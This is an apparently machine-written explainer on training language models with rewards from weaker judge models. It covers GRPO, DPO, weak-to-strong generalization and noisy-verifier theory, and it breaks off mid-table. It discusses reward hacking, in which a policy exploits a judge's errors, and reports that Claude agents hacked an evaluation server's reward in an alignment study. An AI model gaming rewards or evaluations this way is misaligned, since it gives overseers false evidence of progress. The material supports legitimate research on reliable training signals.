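# Training AI models on noisy feedback from small judge models

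## Training on a judge's feedback: the basic parts

A language model first learns to predict text. Developers then train it on tasks and adjust it according to how well it does, which requires a way to grade its outputs. For an arithmetic problem, a short program can compare the model's answer with an answer key. No such program exists for a medical question or a long report, so developers often use a second language model to grade those. The model being trained is the *policy*, and the model that scores, labels or compares its outputs is the *judge*. A *verifier* is anything that marks an output right or wrong, whether a program, an answer key or a judge.

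Training moves the policy toward whatever the judge approves, including outputs it approves by mistake. This is most worrying when the judge is a *weak supervisor*, a source of labels or rewards that is less capable than the policy it trains. In some experiments bad feedback did little damage, and in others it ruined the policy. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, attributes most of that disagreement to the kind of mistake the verifier makes and to the training conditions.

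### Why use a judge, and why a weak one

The simplest reason to use a judge is the lack of an answer key. Much recent progress in mathematics and programming came from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which the policy samples answers, a verifier marks each one, and training makes the approved answers more likely. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026), a developer's report on its own model, notes that such rewards "only reach tasks with a checkable answer", so the developer trained a judge for tasks without one. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) addresses the same limit in medicine and science, where a good answer has to get many things right at once. A strong model wrote a rubric of 7 to 20 weighted criteria for each question. In one version of the method, a judge ruled on each criterion separately, and the reward was the weighted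 share of criteria the answer met. In another, the judge read the whole rubric and gave a single mark from 1 to 10.

Human raters could do this work too, but they cost more. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) estimated that one comparison costs about $0.06 from GPT-4 and $0.67 from a human annotation service, excluding the cost of training the annotators. Human raters also cannot help with some tasks. *Optimizing Language Model's Reasoning Abilities with Weak Supervision* (2024) points to questions so hard that people cannot provide confident answers in large numbers.

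A developer with unlimited money would presumably use the best judge available, but reinforcement learning calls on the judge constantly. Gunjal and colleagues sampled 16 answers to each question, so a judge that rules separately on 7 to 20 criteria must return between 112 and 320 verdicts every time a question comes up. Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured judging time while training a policy with 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers whose count is the usual measure of a model's size). A judge with 8 billion parameters took 24.98 hours, and one with 1.7 billion took 2.33. Size explains only part of the difference, because the large judge wrote out its verdicts while a simple classifier read the small judge's verdicts off its internal activations. Still, the small judge was less than half the size of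 the policy it was training. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, expect that where checking is expensive, a state-of-the-art judge may cost too much, which makes smaller models attractive even though they err in consistent ways.

A judge can also become weaker than the policy as the policy improves. When the policy is the strongest model a developer has, any separate judge is weaker. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gives this as a reason to study poor feedback.

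### Labels, comparisons and scores

The simplest way to use a judge is to have it label the training questions and then train the policy to reproduce the labels. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) made this method well known, using a small model to produce the labels and a larger one as the student. The labels are all fixed before the student's training starts, so nothing the student does affects which wrong labels it sees.

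A judge can also compare. It reads two answers to the same question and picks the better one, and the policy trains on the choices. The standard method here is direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, designed for human choices but which works just as well mechanically with a judge's. A developer samples pairs of answers from a starting model, collects a choice for each pair, and then adjusts the policy to minimize

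loss = −log S(β × (a − b))

over the whole collection. Here *a* is the logarithm of how much more probable the preferred answer has become under the policy than it was under the starting model, *b* is the same quantity for the rejected answer, S is the logistic function (which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1), and β sets how strongly the method holds the policy to its starting point. Each update raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one. The update is larger for pairs that the policy currently ranks the wrong way round. That has an awkward side when the judge errs, because a mislabeled pair is just the sort of pair on which a policy that has learned from the correct ones will disagree, and DPO then pushes harder on the mistake.

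In reinforcement learning, by contrast, the judge scores new answers throughout training. The policy writes a batch of answers, the judge scores them, and training adjusts the policy before it writes the next batch. Suppose a judge gives high marks to any answer that opens with a certain confident phrase. With a fixed collection of labels or pairs, the answers already in the collection limit the harm this flaw can do. In reinforcement learning, the policy will sooner or later produce the phrase by chance. The judge rewards it, so the phrase becomes more common in the next batch, where the judge rewards it again. Repeated sampling and reinforcement therefore act as a search for the judge's mistakes, even if the policy has no intention of exploiting them.

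Developers accept this exposure because models learn more from fresh answers. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) compared two versions of a simple method that trains a model on its own correct answers. One drew the answers from the initial model, and the other drew them from the policy as it changed. The two performed about equally at first, while the policy still resembled the initial model, but the version with fresh answers later did much better. *DeepSeekMath* also warns that an old judge may no longer be adequate once the policy has changed, and it tested retraining the judge on the policy's newer outputs.

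Training on fixed data can also degrade the policy. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that DPO and two related methods degrade when they move the policy too far from its starting point, at all three model sizes tested. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) cites earlier work in which methods with fixed data degraded more than those with fresh samples. The DPO formula suggests how this can happen with no judge in the loop. Only the difference between *a* and *b* matters, so the policy can make both answers less likely and drift toward text that nobody labeled. It is then extrapolating badly from old verdicts, not learning to exploit the judge's weak spots, because that would require new verdicts.

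The search depends on whether the data is fixed or fresh, and it can also use a judge that only compares answers. *MENLO* (2025) had a judge compare pairs drawn from eight fresh answers, averaged each answer's results, and used the averages as rewards for reinforcement learning. DPO-style methods also have online versions. *Reward-aware Preference Optimization* (2025) describes its fully online variant as vulnerable to reward hacking, and a variant that collects new answers in a few separate rounds as much less so.

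### One step of GRPO

Most of the reinforcement learning experiments on noisy judges use group relative policy optimization (GRPO) or a close relative. *DeepSeekMath* introduced it as a cheaper form of an older algorithm, PPO, which needs a second network to estimate how well the policy should expect to do. GRPO gets its estimate by comparing several answers to the same question. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, break a step into four parts:

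1. The policy writes a group of answers to one question.
2. The verifier gives each answer a reward, often simply 1 for right and 0 for wrong.
3. The algorithm converts each reward into an *advantage*, which is how far the reward lies above or below the group's average, in standard deviations.
4. An update makes answers with positive advantages more likely and answers with negative advantages less likely, in proportion to the size of the advantage.

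The formula for the third part is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − μ) / σ

where rᵢ is the reward of answer *i*, μ is the average reward in the group and σ is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. In practice a tiny constant added to σ prevents division by zero. The standard version also limits how much one update can change the policy ("clipping") and adds a penalty for drifting away from a reference model (the "KL penalty").

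If the policy writes eight answers to a question and two are correct, a perfect judge gives two rewards of 1 and six of 0. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.433. Subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation gives each correct answer (1 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about +1.73, and each wrong answer about −0.58.

| The judge's verdicts | Advantage of accepted answers | Advantage of rejected answers | Effect on the misjudged answer |
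|---|---|---|---|
| All eight right | +1.73 | −0.58 | none misjudged |
| One wrong answer accepted | +1.29 | −0.77 | wrong answer rises from −0.58 to +1.29 |
| One correct answer rejected | +2.65 | −0.38 | correct answer falls from +1.73 to −0.38 |

When the judge accepts one wrong answer, training reinforces it as strongly as each of the two correct ones. Each correct answer gets about a quarter less reinforcement than it would have under accurate judging, and a third of the group's total reinforcement goes to the wrong answer. When the judge instead rejects one of the two correct answers, training mildly discourages that answer, but it reinforces the other more strongly and reinforces no wrong answers.

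These figures use the formula in *Klear-Reasoner* (2025), which computes the standard deviation by dividing by the number of answers. Some software divides by one less than that number, which changes +1.73 and −0.58 to +1.62 and −0.54. The signs and proportions stay the same.

Two features of the formula matter a lot when the judge is unreliable. If every answer in a group gets the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the policy learns nothing from that group. Nearly unanimous groups produce the largest advantages, a bias that *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out in its account of GRPO. If all eight answers to a hard question are wrong and the judge accepts one, that answer gets an advantage of +2.65, more than either correct answer got from the perfect judge. A weak judge seems most likely to make mistakes on hard questions, where a wrongly accepted answer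 also gets the largest advantage.

The basic form of GRPO also assigns the same advantage to every token, or word fragment, in an answer. The update therefore gives the step that earned the reward no more weight than an opening phrase that happened to come with it.

### Describing a judge's errors

The terms for a verifier's errors come from diagnostic testing. A *false positive* is a wrong answer that the verifier accepts, and a *false negative* is a correct answer that it rejects. For example, a program that compares text character by character produces a false negative when the answer key has "1/2" and the policy writes "0.5". The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of wrong answers that the verifier accepts, and the false negative rate (FNR) is the share of correct answers that it rejects.

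*Youden's index*, written J, combines the two rates:

J = 1 − FNR − FPR

J equals the share of correct outputs accepted minus the share of wrong outputs accepted. A machine that accepts 95% of genuine banknotes and 10% of forged ones has a J of 0.85. A perfect machine has a J of 1, one that decides by coin toss has a J of 0, and one that accepts forged notes more often than genuine ones has a negative J. Rad and colleagues base their theory of noisy training on J.

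J is more informative here than plain accuracy. In the group of eight answers above, a judge that rejected everything would be right 75% of the time, but its J would be 0 and the policy would learn nothing from it. The share of the policy's answers that are correct also matters. If both of a judge's error rates are 10%, its J is 0.8. About a quarter of the answers it accepts will be wrong if a quarter of the policy's answers are correct, and about two thirds will be wrong if only one in twenty is correct.

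Error rates also don't show whether the mistakes follow a pattern. *Random error* depends only on whether the output is correct. A loose wire that occasionally reverses the banknote machine's verdict, whatever the note looks like, causes random error. *Systematic error* depends on some feature of the question or the output, as when the machine accepts any paper with a strip of foil stuck to it. A forger can exploit the foil but not the loose wire. Egashira and colleagues apply this distinction to training, where the rates of random error stay constant but the rates of systematic error can shift as the policy learns to trigger some mistakes and avoid others. A false positive rate measured before training may therefore be a poor guide to the rate a thousand steps later.

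### Testing for robustness

To find out how much a bad supervisor matters, researchers train several copies of the same starting policy on feedback of different quality, keeping the questions, algorithm and length of training the same.

Some researchers produce bad feedback by damaging a good verifier. Egashira and colleagues used arithmetic problems, which a program can always solve correctly. They reversed some of the verifier's verdicts at random, or had it accept any answer that contained a chosen word. Rahman and colleagues corrupted the labels of a chosen fraction of the training questions, from none to 90%. Researchers who use this method know exactly what errors they introduced, but those errors may not resemble those of any judge that developers use.

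Other studies swap one real judge for another. Xie and colleagues changed only the judge, keeping the policy, training schedule and final evaluator the same. *QUBRIC* (2026) did the same with three judges and found that they differed in more than their reliability. One tended to reward longer answers, and another produced fewer groups in which every answer passed or every answer failed. Swapping judges is more realistic, but it makes it harder to attribute a difference in the results to any one cause.

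Each run should produce two curves. One shows the training reward, which the judge assigns and the algorithm tries to raise. The other shows the score from a *reference evaluator*, a more trusted check such as executed tests, verified answers or a stronger judge. Egashira and colleagues computed both from the same 256 answers at each step, so any gap between the curves came from the verifier's errors and not from a difference in the questions. If the training reward rises but the reference score does not, the policy is *reward hacking*. The training reward alone cannot reveal this, because it can rise whether the policy is improving or exploiting the judge. Studies that train the model to imitate labels have no reward to plot, so they usually report a single figure, the performance gap recovered (PGR). This is the share of the gap between the weak supervisor and a fully supervised strong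 model that weak supervision closes.

The reference evaluator also needs checking. In *QUBRIC*'s comparison, one of the three judges, Claude Sonnet 4.6, was also the final evaluator, so the evaluation of that run was not independent of its training judge. Gupta and Joshi ask researchers to report the verifier's error rates on the policy's own outputs at both the start and the end of training. They also ask for more than one model family and either several random seeds or a measure of the variation between runs, which seems like a minimum requirement given that two runs with identical settings can end differently.

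Egashira and colleagues define four broad patterns of results by comparing the reference score with that of a run on clean rewards. With *no loss*, the two scores are practically the same throughout. With *delay*, the noisy run lags behind but ends at about the same level. With a *plateau*, the reference score rises and then settles below the clean run's level. With *collapse*, it eventually falls, sometimes to far below where the policy started, while the training reward may keep rising.

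A delayed run that stops early looks the same as one that has plateaued. The training reward can help to distinguish them. If the judge accepts nearly every answer while the reference score is still low, the answers in most groups all get the same reward, so their advantages are zero and there is little signal for further training.

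## Learning from a small model's labels

The simplest experiments on weak supervision use fixed labels and no reinforcement learning. Most of them follow *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, which Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI published in December 2023. The paper's models are long out of date, but later work still uses its experimental design and scoring method.

Burns and colleagues were ultimately interested in human oversight. Developers trained assistants mainly on human ratings, which works as long as people can tell good behavior from bad. People couldn't do this reliably for, say, a million lines of complicated code written by a system more capable than any programmer. No such system existed to experiment on, so the researchers used a small model in place of the human supervisor and a larger model in place of the superhuman system.

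### The weak-to-strong experiment

The experiment consists of three training runs:

1. Fine-tune a small pretrained model on half of a dataset, using the correct labels. This model is the weak supervisor.
2. Have the supervisor label the other half, and fine-tune a large pretrained model on those labels. This model is the student.
3. Fine-tune a second copy of the large model on correct labels. Its score is the ceiling, an estimate of what the large model can do with perfect supervision.

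All three models then take the same test, on questions with known answers.

The second run trains the student only to match its supervisor, but the student could still end up better than the supervisor, rather than copying its mistakes, if it already knows most of what the task requires. A model that can write complicated code presumably also has some internal grasp of whether a piece of code does what the user asked. In that case the labels only have to indicate which skill the task calls for, not teach it, and labels with many mistakes might be good enough for that.

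The performance gap recovered measures how far this hope comes true:

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

Suppose the supervisor scores 60%, the student 75% and the ceiling model 85%. The student has gained 15 of a possible 25 points, so the PGR is 60%. A student that only matches its supervisor has a PGR of zero, and one that does worse has a negative PGR. Because PGR is a share of the gap, it doesn't show how large the gap was. If the supervisor scores 80%, the student 83% and the ceiling model 85%, the PGR is also 60%, but the student has gained only three points.

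### Language tasks, chess and reward modeling

Burns and colleagues ran the experiment with models from the GPT-4 family, whose pretraining compute spanned seven orders of magnitude. The student beat its supervisor in nearly every setting, though the margin varied widely.

The language tasks came from 22 public datasets on subjects such as ethics, commonsense reasoning and sentiment, all converted into yes-or-no questions. Even when the supervisor was very small and the student very large, the PGR was above 20%, and for the largest students it was often above 50%. Better supervisors and larger students both raised the PGR. The effect of student size is encouraging for anyone who hopes to supervise still larger models.

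In the chess experiments, a model read the moves leading up to a puzzle and had to name the best next move. The PGR was close to zero with the smallest supervisors and could exceed 40% when supervisor and student were close in size. Here larger students recovered a smaller share of the gap. Training on labels from very weak supervisors even made some students worse than they were before fine-tuning. PGR doesn't show this decline because it compares the student with its supervisor, not with the same model before fine-tuning.

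Small gaps worked well in chess, so the researchers tried crossing a large gap in steps. The smallest model labels data for a slightly larger one, which labels new data for the next, and so on. This "bootstrapping" clearly helped in chess. In preliminary tests, it helped only a little on language tasks and not at all in reward modeling.

Reward modeling is the setting closest to training with a judge, and it gave the worst results. A reward model predicts which of two replies a person would prefer, and the data were human comparisons that OpenAI had used for ChatGPT. The PGR was usually around 10% and almost never above 20%, even when supervisor and student were similar in size. Training the student first on the text of the replies, without preference labels, added roughly 10 to 20 points. Burns and colleagues measured only the accuracy of these reward models and didn't train a policy against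 them. They list as an open question whether such a model would remain reliable when a policy is trained against it.

### When the student copies the supervisor's mistakes

The students did learn some of their supervisors' errors. When the gap between the two models was large, the student's true accuracy often rose and then fell within the first pass through the dataset. Stopping at the peak would have given a PGR about 15 points higher on language tasks and about 5 points higher in reward modeling than training to the end. Finding the peak requires the correct answers, which a developer in this situation doesn't have.

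Agreement rates show the copying more directly. If a supervisor is right on 60% of questions and the student agrees with it on 75%, then the student repeats the supervisor's mistakes on at least 15% of questions. In the experiments, agreement was often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy. Larger students repeated fewer of the mistakes than smaller ones, even though they had more capacity to memorize them.

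Burns and colleagues tried to reduce the copying with an *auxiliary confidence loss*, which trains the student partly on its own answers. For a yes-or-no question, the student's training target becomes

target = (1 − α) × w + α × s

where *w* is the supervisor's probability of "yes", *s* is the student's own current answer rounded to 1 or 0, and α sets how much weight the student's answer gets. For the largest students, α rose from 0 to 0.75 over the first fifth of training. Suppose the supervisor puts the probability of "yes" at 0.7 and the student leans toward "no". At the start the target is 0.7, so training pushes the student toward "yes". Once α reaches 0.75, the target is 0.25 × 0.7, or 0.175, and training pushes the student toward its own "no".

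This raised the median PGR on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80% with the smallest supervisor and the largest student, but it made small students slightly worse. That fits the method's assumption that the student is usually right when it firmly disagrees with the supervisor, since a small student is less likely to be right. The rounding rule fixes what share of the answers should be "yes", so the method suits tasks with a few possible answers in known proportions and doesn't carry over directly to essays or proofs.

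How well these methods work depends on the kind of errors the supervisor makes as well as how often it makes them. The researchers made several sets of labels with identical error rates but different kinds of error. When the errors were random, students often kept improving throughout training, because the errors had no pattern to learn. When the errors fell on the longest questions, students learned the pattern quickly. In the most extreme test, the researchers added a sentence to every question stating the supervisor's verdict, so students could easily copy it. The average PGR fell from around 20% to 0.2%, and with the confidence loss it fell from around 80% to 4.6%.

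That last result is relevant to the first of two differences that Burns and colleagues point out between their setup and the real problem. Future models will probably be very good at predicting what people would say, including their mistakes, because so much of the models' training data comes from people. The large models in these experiments had no comparable practice at predicting small models, so human errors may be easier to copy than the small models' errors.

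The second difference is that the pretraining data already contained human-level work on many of these tasks, such as answers to science questions on internet forums. Nobody can pretrain a model on similar examples of superhuman work, so superhuman skills may be harder to draw out. An image experiment partly addresses this by using a student pretrained on images without labels. Its supervisor, an old image classifier called AlexNet, was right 56.6% of the time. The student reached 64.2% against a ceiling of 74.9%, a PGR of 41.5%. Weak supervision can therefore draw out some knowledge learned without labels, but both differences still suggest that the main results are too optimistic.

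In 2026, Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* described two human researchers who spent seven days improving the best earlier methods and reached a PGR of 23%, using a supervisor of 0.5 billion parameters and a student of 4 billion. A team of Claude agents then reached 97% in five more days, at a cost of about $18,000. The agents had access to an evaluation server, and Anthropic reports that they hacked the reward in ways its researchers hadn't anticipated. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* adds that the gains vanished in production. A near-perfect PGR on one dataset is therefore weak evidence that a method works in general.

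### Why a student can beat its teacher

In *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024) distinguish between a successful student's ability to correct some of the wrong labels it trained on (*pseudolabel correction*) and its ability to handle questions that the supervisor left unlabeled (*coverage expansion*).

The running example is a supervisor with two crude rules for labeling movie reviews and similar texts. It labels a text positive if it contains "incredible" and negative if it contains "horrible", and it leaves everything else unlabeled. A student that only counts words can fit these labels perfectly by memorizing the two words, in which case it learns nothing new. A student that starts from a pretrained representation of meaning is more accurate than the rules where they apply, and also does reasonably well on texts that contain neither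 word.

The student can correct a wrong label when most of the input's neighbors, meaning the inputs it treats as similar, have correct labels. Suppose the rules wrongly label a sarcastic review positive because it contains "incredible", but its nine closest neighbors are negative reviews with correct labels. If the student gives similar reviews the same answer, it can call all ten positive and contradict nine labels, or call all ten negative and contradict one. Training to match the labels favors the second choice, which is correct. The same reasoning applies to a review with no label, as long as most of its neighbors have correct labels.

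Lang and colleagues turn this picture into a condition called *expansion*. Let B be the inputs with wrong labels or none, and A the inputs with correct labels. Expansion holds if, for some constant *c*, the neighbors of any sizable part of B make up more than *c* × *p* of A, where *p* is the fraction of B in that part. Under this condition, and if the supervisor is wrong on fewer than half of the labeled inputs in each class, they can bound the student's true error using its disagreement with the weak labels. Earlier proofs of this type required that the student's answer never change between neighbors, but theirs requires only that it rarely change on average, which is much closer to how real models behave.

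Random errors easily satisfy the condition because they are scattered among correct labels, but systematic errors may not. If the supervisor mislabels every sarcastic review, the neighbors of a mislabeled review are mostly mislabeled too, so the student has few correct labels nearby to learn from. This probably explains why students in the OpenAI experiments performed so differently when trained on labels with the same error rate.

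Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove limits on how much a student can gain. Let E stand for a model's error against the truth, and D for the disagreement between student and teacher, with both measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another). For classification tasks they show that

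E(teacher) − C√D ≤ E(student) ≤ E(teacher) + C√D

where C is a positive constant. The left side means that a student can be much better than its teacher only if it disagrees with the teacher a lot. Training reduces precisely this disagreement, so the objective itself works against the improvement. The right side limits how much worse the student can get, but it doesn't guarantee any improvement. A teacher with a smaller error improves both limits.

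A similar result holds for calibration. A well-calibrated model is right about 70% of the time when it reports 70% confidence. Yao and colleagues show that the student's calibration error differs from the teacher's by at most 2√(1 − e⁻ᴰ), on a scale from 0 to 2. If D is 0.01, the difference is at most about 0.2. A student that imitates its teacher closely therefore also picks up the teacher's overconfidence or underconfidence.

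Experiments tested these ideas on small models from the GPT-2 and Pythia families, which learned to pick the more harmless of two replies. Students performed better when they had better teachers. With longer training, the students resembled their teachers more and became less accurate. GPT-2-XL, the largest model, was supervised by GPT-2-Base, the smallest, and its accuracy eventually fell below GPT-2-Base's 90.95%.

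The same paper also contains a guarantee of improvement, which extends a 2024 theorem by Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur. Under certain assumptions,

E(student) ≤ E(teacher) − D

D is now measured in the opposite direction, from student to teacher. If the teacher's error is 0.20 and the disagreement is 0.05, the student's error is at most 0.15. The theorem covers regression, where the model predicts a number. It assumes that the student can learn the true function, and that it can also learn any weighted average of two functions it can learn. The second assumption holds, for instance, when training adjusts only the model's last linear layer.

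Geometrically, the student ends up at the point nearest to the teacher among all the points it can reach. The truth is also one of those points, so moving from the teacher to the student brings us closer to the truth. The student's gain comes entirely from features of the teacher that it cannot reproduce. A large network with all its weights free to change can reproduce almost anything if it trains long enough. D then shrinks toward zero, and the guaranteed improvement shrinks with it. This fits the experiments in which students did well early in training and then got worse.

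### Preference labels that matched human feedback

Most of the experiments so far involve choosing among fixed answers, but developers mostly want models that write text. Two 2025 studies that used small models to supervise preference training reached nearly opposite conclusions.

Tao and Li (2025), in *Your Weak LLM Is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment*, used OPT-125M, a model with 125 million parameters, to label training data for a larger model. The data were about 100,000 pairs of chatbot replies from Anthropic's collection of human judgments on helpfulness and harmlessness. They trained OPT-125M on half of the pairs, with the human labels, and had it choose the better reply in each remaining pair. They then fine-tuned the larger model on the replies OPT-125M chose and ran DPO on those choices. For comparison, they trained an identical larger model on the same remaining pairs with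 the human labels. They scored the results with a separate reward model of about 7 billion parameters, whose score they call the "gold reward".

Students trained on OPT-125M's labels scored higher than students trained on human labels at every size tested. Students with 1.3 billion parameters scored 4.84 with OPT-125M's labels and 4.63 with human labels, and students with 13 billion scored 6.91 and 6.69. The same pattern held for three newer models with 7 billion parameters and on a second dataset, which consisted of Reddit summaries. The size of the labeler hardly mattered. Labels from a trained model with 8 billion parameters gave a score of 4.91, and labels from GPT-4, which was only prompted, gave 4.52.

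"Matched" is a safer summary than "beat". When Tao and Li repeated the smallest comparison with five other random splits of the data, the averages were 4.81 and 4.67, a difference no larger than the normal variation between runs. When GPT-4 compared replies from the two kinds of student, neither kind was clearly better.

Even a match is surprising, because OPT-125M agreed with the human labels on only 60.6% of the pairs, and a coin toss would agree on 50%. Tao and Li investigated by training the student with 1.3 billion parameters on different sets of labels:

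| Training labels | Agreement with human labels | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| None (the pretrained student) | – | about 2.2 |
| Human labels | 100% | 4.63 |
| OPT-125M's labels | 60.6% | 4.84 |
| Human labels, 39.4% reversed at random | 60.6% | 3.91 |
| Only the pairs where OPT-125M disagreed with people | 0% | 4.01 |
| Only randomly chosen pairs, all reversed | 0% | 1.53 |

Reversing labels at random did far more damage than OPT-125M's disagreements with people. One reason is that OPT-125M mostly disagreed with people about close calls. The reply that people preferred scored an average of 2.27 points higher than the other when OPT-125M agreed with them, but only 0.36 points higher when it disagreed.

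The human labels were also far from perfect. In 44.3% of the disagreements, the gold reward model agreed with OPT-125M. Disagreements made up 39.4% of all pairs, so by this measure the human labels' accuracy was only about 4.5 percentage points higher. The result mostly shows that a tiny model can be about as good as a crowd worker at a noisy task where many of the choices hardly matter. The gold reward model can also be wrong, though, and it might share some of OPT-125M's biases.

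### Comparisons that stopped helping

*Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision* (Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt, 2025) studies training in which both stages rely on unreliable supervision from a small model. The small model learned a task from correct examples and then wrote solutions to new questions, and a larger model learned from those solutions. A second copy of the small model, trained to pick the better of two answers, then compared pairs of the larger model's answers for several rounds of DPO. The tasks were grade-school math problems (GSM8K), database queries (BIRD) and a mix of ordinary instructions and unsafe requests (SaferPaca). The models had 2, 7 and 70 billion parameters, and the supervisor was always smaller than the student.

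Much as in OpenAI's experiments, the larger model did better after the first stage than the small model whose solutions it was trained on, but clearly worse than it would have with correct solutions. DPO was meant to close some of the remaining gap, but in all four combinations of task and model it helped little or not at all, or made the model worse.

The researchers attribute this to a trade-off in setting β, which controls how close the policy stays to its starting point. With perfect comparisons, a low β worked best because it let the policy change enough to unlearn its initial errors. With comparisons from the small model, a low β led the policy to overfit the judge's mistakes and lose accuracy. A high β prevented this but also kept the policy close to a starting point full of errors. Only a narrow range of settings produced any gain.

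Their alternative, *iterative label refinement*, uses the same kind of comparisons to repair the training examples:

1. Split the examples into two halves and train a separate model on each half.
2. Have each model write new solutions for the half it hasn't seen, so that it can't simply repeat the errors it has memorized.
3. Have the small judge compare each new solution with the existing one, and replace the existing one if the judge prefers the new one. Replace at most 15% of the examples per round, starting with those where the judge is most confident.
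4. Train a new model from the original pretrained weights on the revised examples.

A mistaken verdict in this procedure spoils one example among thousands, and the next round may correct it. Each model starts afresh, so it doesn't inherit the previous model's errors. The judge is still essential, since performance fell on every task when Ye and colleagues replaced examples without using it.

The accuracy on math problems, with a supervisor of 2 billion parameters and a student of 7 billion, was as follows:

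| Method | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 35.9% | 35.2% | 34.6% | 34.1% |
| cDPO, designed for mislabeled pairs | 35.9% | 35.4% | 35.6% | 35.3% |
| Iterative label refinement | 36.5% | 37.4% | 38.5% | 37.9% |

The gains are modest, but refinement also beat DPO in the other three combinations. Two more versions of DPO designed for noisy labels didn't help much either. Ye and colleagues suggest this is because these methods are built for random mistakes, while a small model's mistakes follow a pattern. With perfect comparisons, refinement brought the accuracy of the training examples close to that of a model trained on correct solutions, and sometimes above it. Refinement should therefore combine well with methods that improve the judge, such as written critiques.

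They also ran a smaller test with people, who had a minute or two to write each answer and up to a minute for each comparison. Refinement again did better than DPO, but this time DPO did improve the model before leveling off. The researchers think comparing replies to everyday instructions is fairly easy even in a hurry, so the human comparisons were probably more reliable than the small model's.

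### What could explain the difference

The two studies contradict each other less than their titles suggest, partly because they use different baselines. Tao and Li asked whether weak labels are as good as noisy human labels. Ye and colleagues asked whether weak comparisons add anything for a model that has already learned from weak examples, and they checked whether the answers were correct.

The starting points also differed. OPT-125M only chose among replies already in the dataset, whereas the small models in the refinement study wrote the solutions that the student first learned from. This difference can't be the whole explanation, because when Ye and colleagues gave DPO perfect comparisons on the math task, it improved the model from the same flawed starting point. The quality of the comparisons must therefore matter a great deal.

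A mistaken comparison probably does more harm in math than in conversation. Choosing the worse of two chatbot replies matters little if they are about equally good, but when only one of two solutions to a math problem is right, a mistake means choosing an incorrect solution.

The judges' training may matter even more. OPT-125M labeled pairs from the same collection it had trained on. The judge in the refinement study had learned to tell correct solutions from a small model's poor attempts, but then had to compare two answers from a larger model, both of which might be wrong in unfamiliar ways. Each round of DPO also produced new answers for this judge to compare, much as reinforcement learning does, while OPT-125M labeled a fixed set of pairs once.

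Neither study varied these factors one at a time, and Ye and colleagues don't report how often their small judge was wrong, so we can't compare the studies at equal error rates. A better test would use one labeler on both kinds of task and measure its error rate on the student's own answers in every round.

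## Random judge errors: slower learning or reversed learning

In reinforcement learning, the judge gives new verdicts at every step. If its mistakes are random, it may accept a wrong answer at one step and reject it at the next, so the errors might average out over a long run. In *Rate or Fate?* (January 2026, presented at ICML later that year), Rad and colleagues worked out when that should happen. They asked whether errors change only the rate at which a policy learns or also its fate, meaning the accuracy it ends up with.

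In their analysis, the outcome depends on Youden's index J. If J is positive, the verifier accepts correct answers more often than wrong ones, and the policy improves. With unlimited training, it reaches the same accuracy as it would with a perfect verifier. If J is negative, the policy gets steadily worse. Experiments have mostly supported the claim about whether the policy improves or worsens, but the claim about final accuracy is less certain because it requires conditions that real training runs rarely meet.

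### From error rates to a speed of learning

Take a single question and sort the policy's possible answers into good and bad. Let p be the probability that the policy gives a bad one. The chance that the verifier accepts a sampled answer, and so gives it a reward of 1, is

q = (1 − FNR) × (1 − p) + FPR × p

The first part counts the correct answers that the verifier accepts, and the second part counts the wrong ones. The same formula can be written as q = (1 − FNR) − J × p. The standard deviation of the reward is σ = √(q × (1 − q)).

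Rad and colleagues assume groups so large that the average and standard deviation of the group's rewards equal q and σ. A good answer earns 1 − FNR on average and a bad one earns FPR, so their average advantages are

good answers: J × p / σ

bad answers: −J × (1 − p) / σ

The gap between the two is J/σ. GRPO removes general leniency from this gap by subtracting the average. If a verifier starts accepting ten more of every hundred good answers and ten more of every hundred bad ones, J stays the same.

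The last step turns this gap into a change in p. The policy assigns each kind of answer an internal score, and the logistic function turns the difference between the scores into the probability p. Averaged over the sampled answers, one update changes that difference by an amount proportional to −p(1 − p) × J/σ. Converting the change into a probability brings in p(1 − p) a second time, because a probability close to 0 or 1 barely responds to a small change in score. With a learning rate of η, the result is

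change in p per step = −η × (J/σ) × [p(1 − p)]²

When p is strictly between 0 and 1, everything on the right except the minus sign and J is positive. The sign of J therefore determines whether p rises or falls.

### Three regimes

When J is above zero, p falls toward 0 and the policy's answers become correct, while a J below zero makes p rise toward 1. When J is exactly zero, training does not push p in either direction on average, but the policy still changes randomly because real groups are small. Rad and colleagues compare this to genetic drift in a small population. These random changes shrink with the square root of the number of answers per group.

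The prediction about final accuracy follows from the same equation. For any positive J, p falls from every starting point between 0 and 1, and there is no value in between at which it could stop. A noisy verifier takes the policy through the same values of p as a perfect one, only more slowly. Rad and colleagues estimate that a J of 0.5 roughly doubles the number of steps. (Their printed formula makes speed proportional to 1/J, which must be a slip for J, since it would mean that noise speeds up learning.)

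Suppose a policy gets 70% of its answers wrong, and compare three verifiers:

| Verifier | J | q | σ | Gap (J/σ) | Speed compared with a perfect verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 1.0 | 0.30 | 0.46 | 2.18 | 100% |
| Accepts 90% of correct and 30% of wrong answers | 0.6 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 1.20 | 55% |
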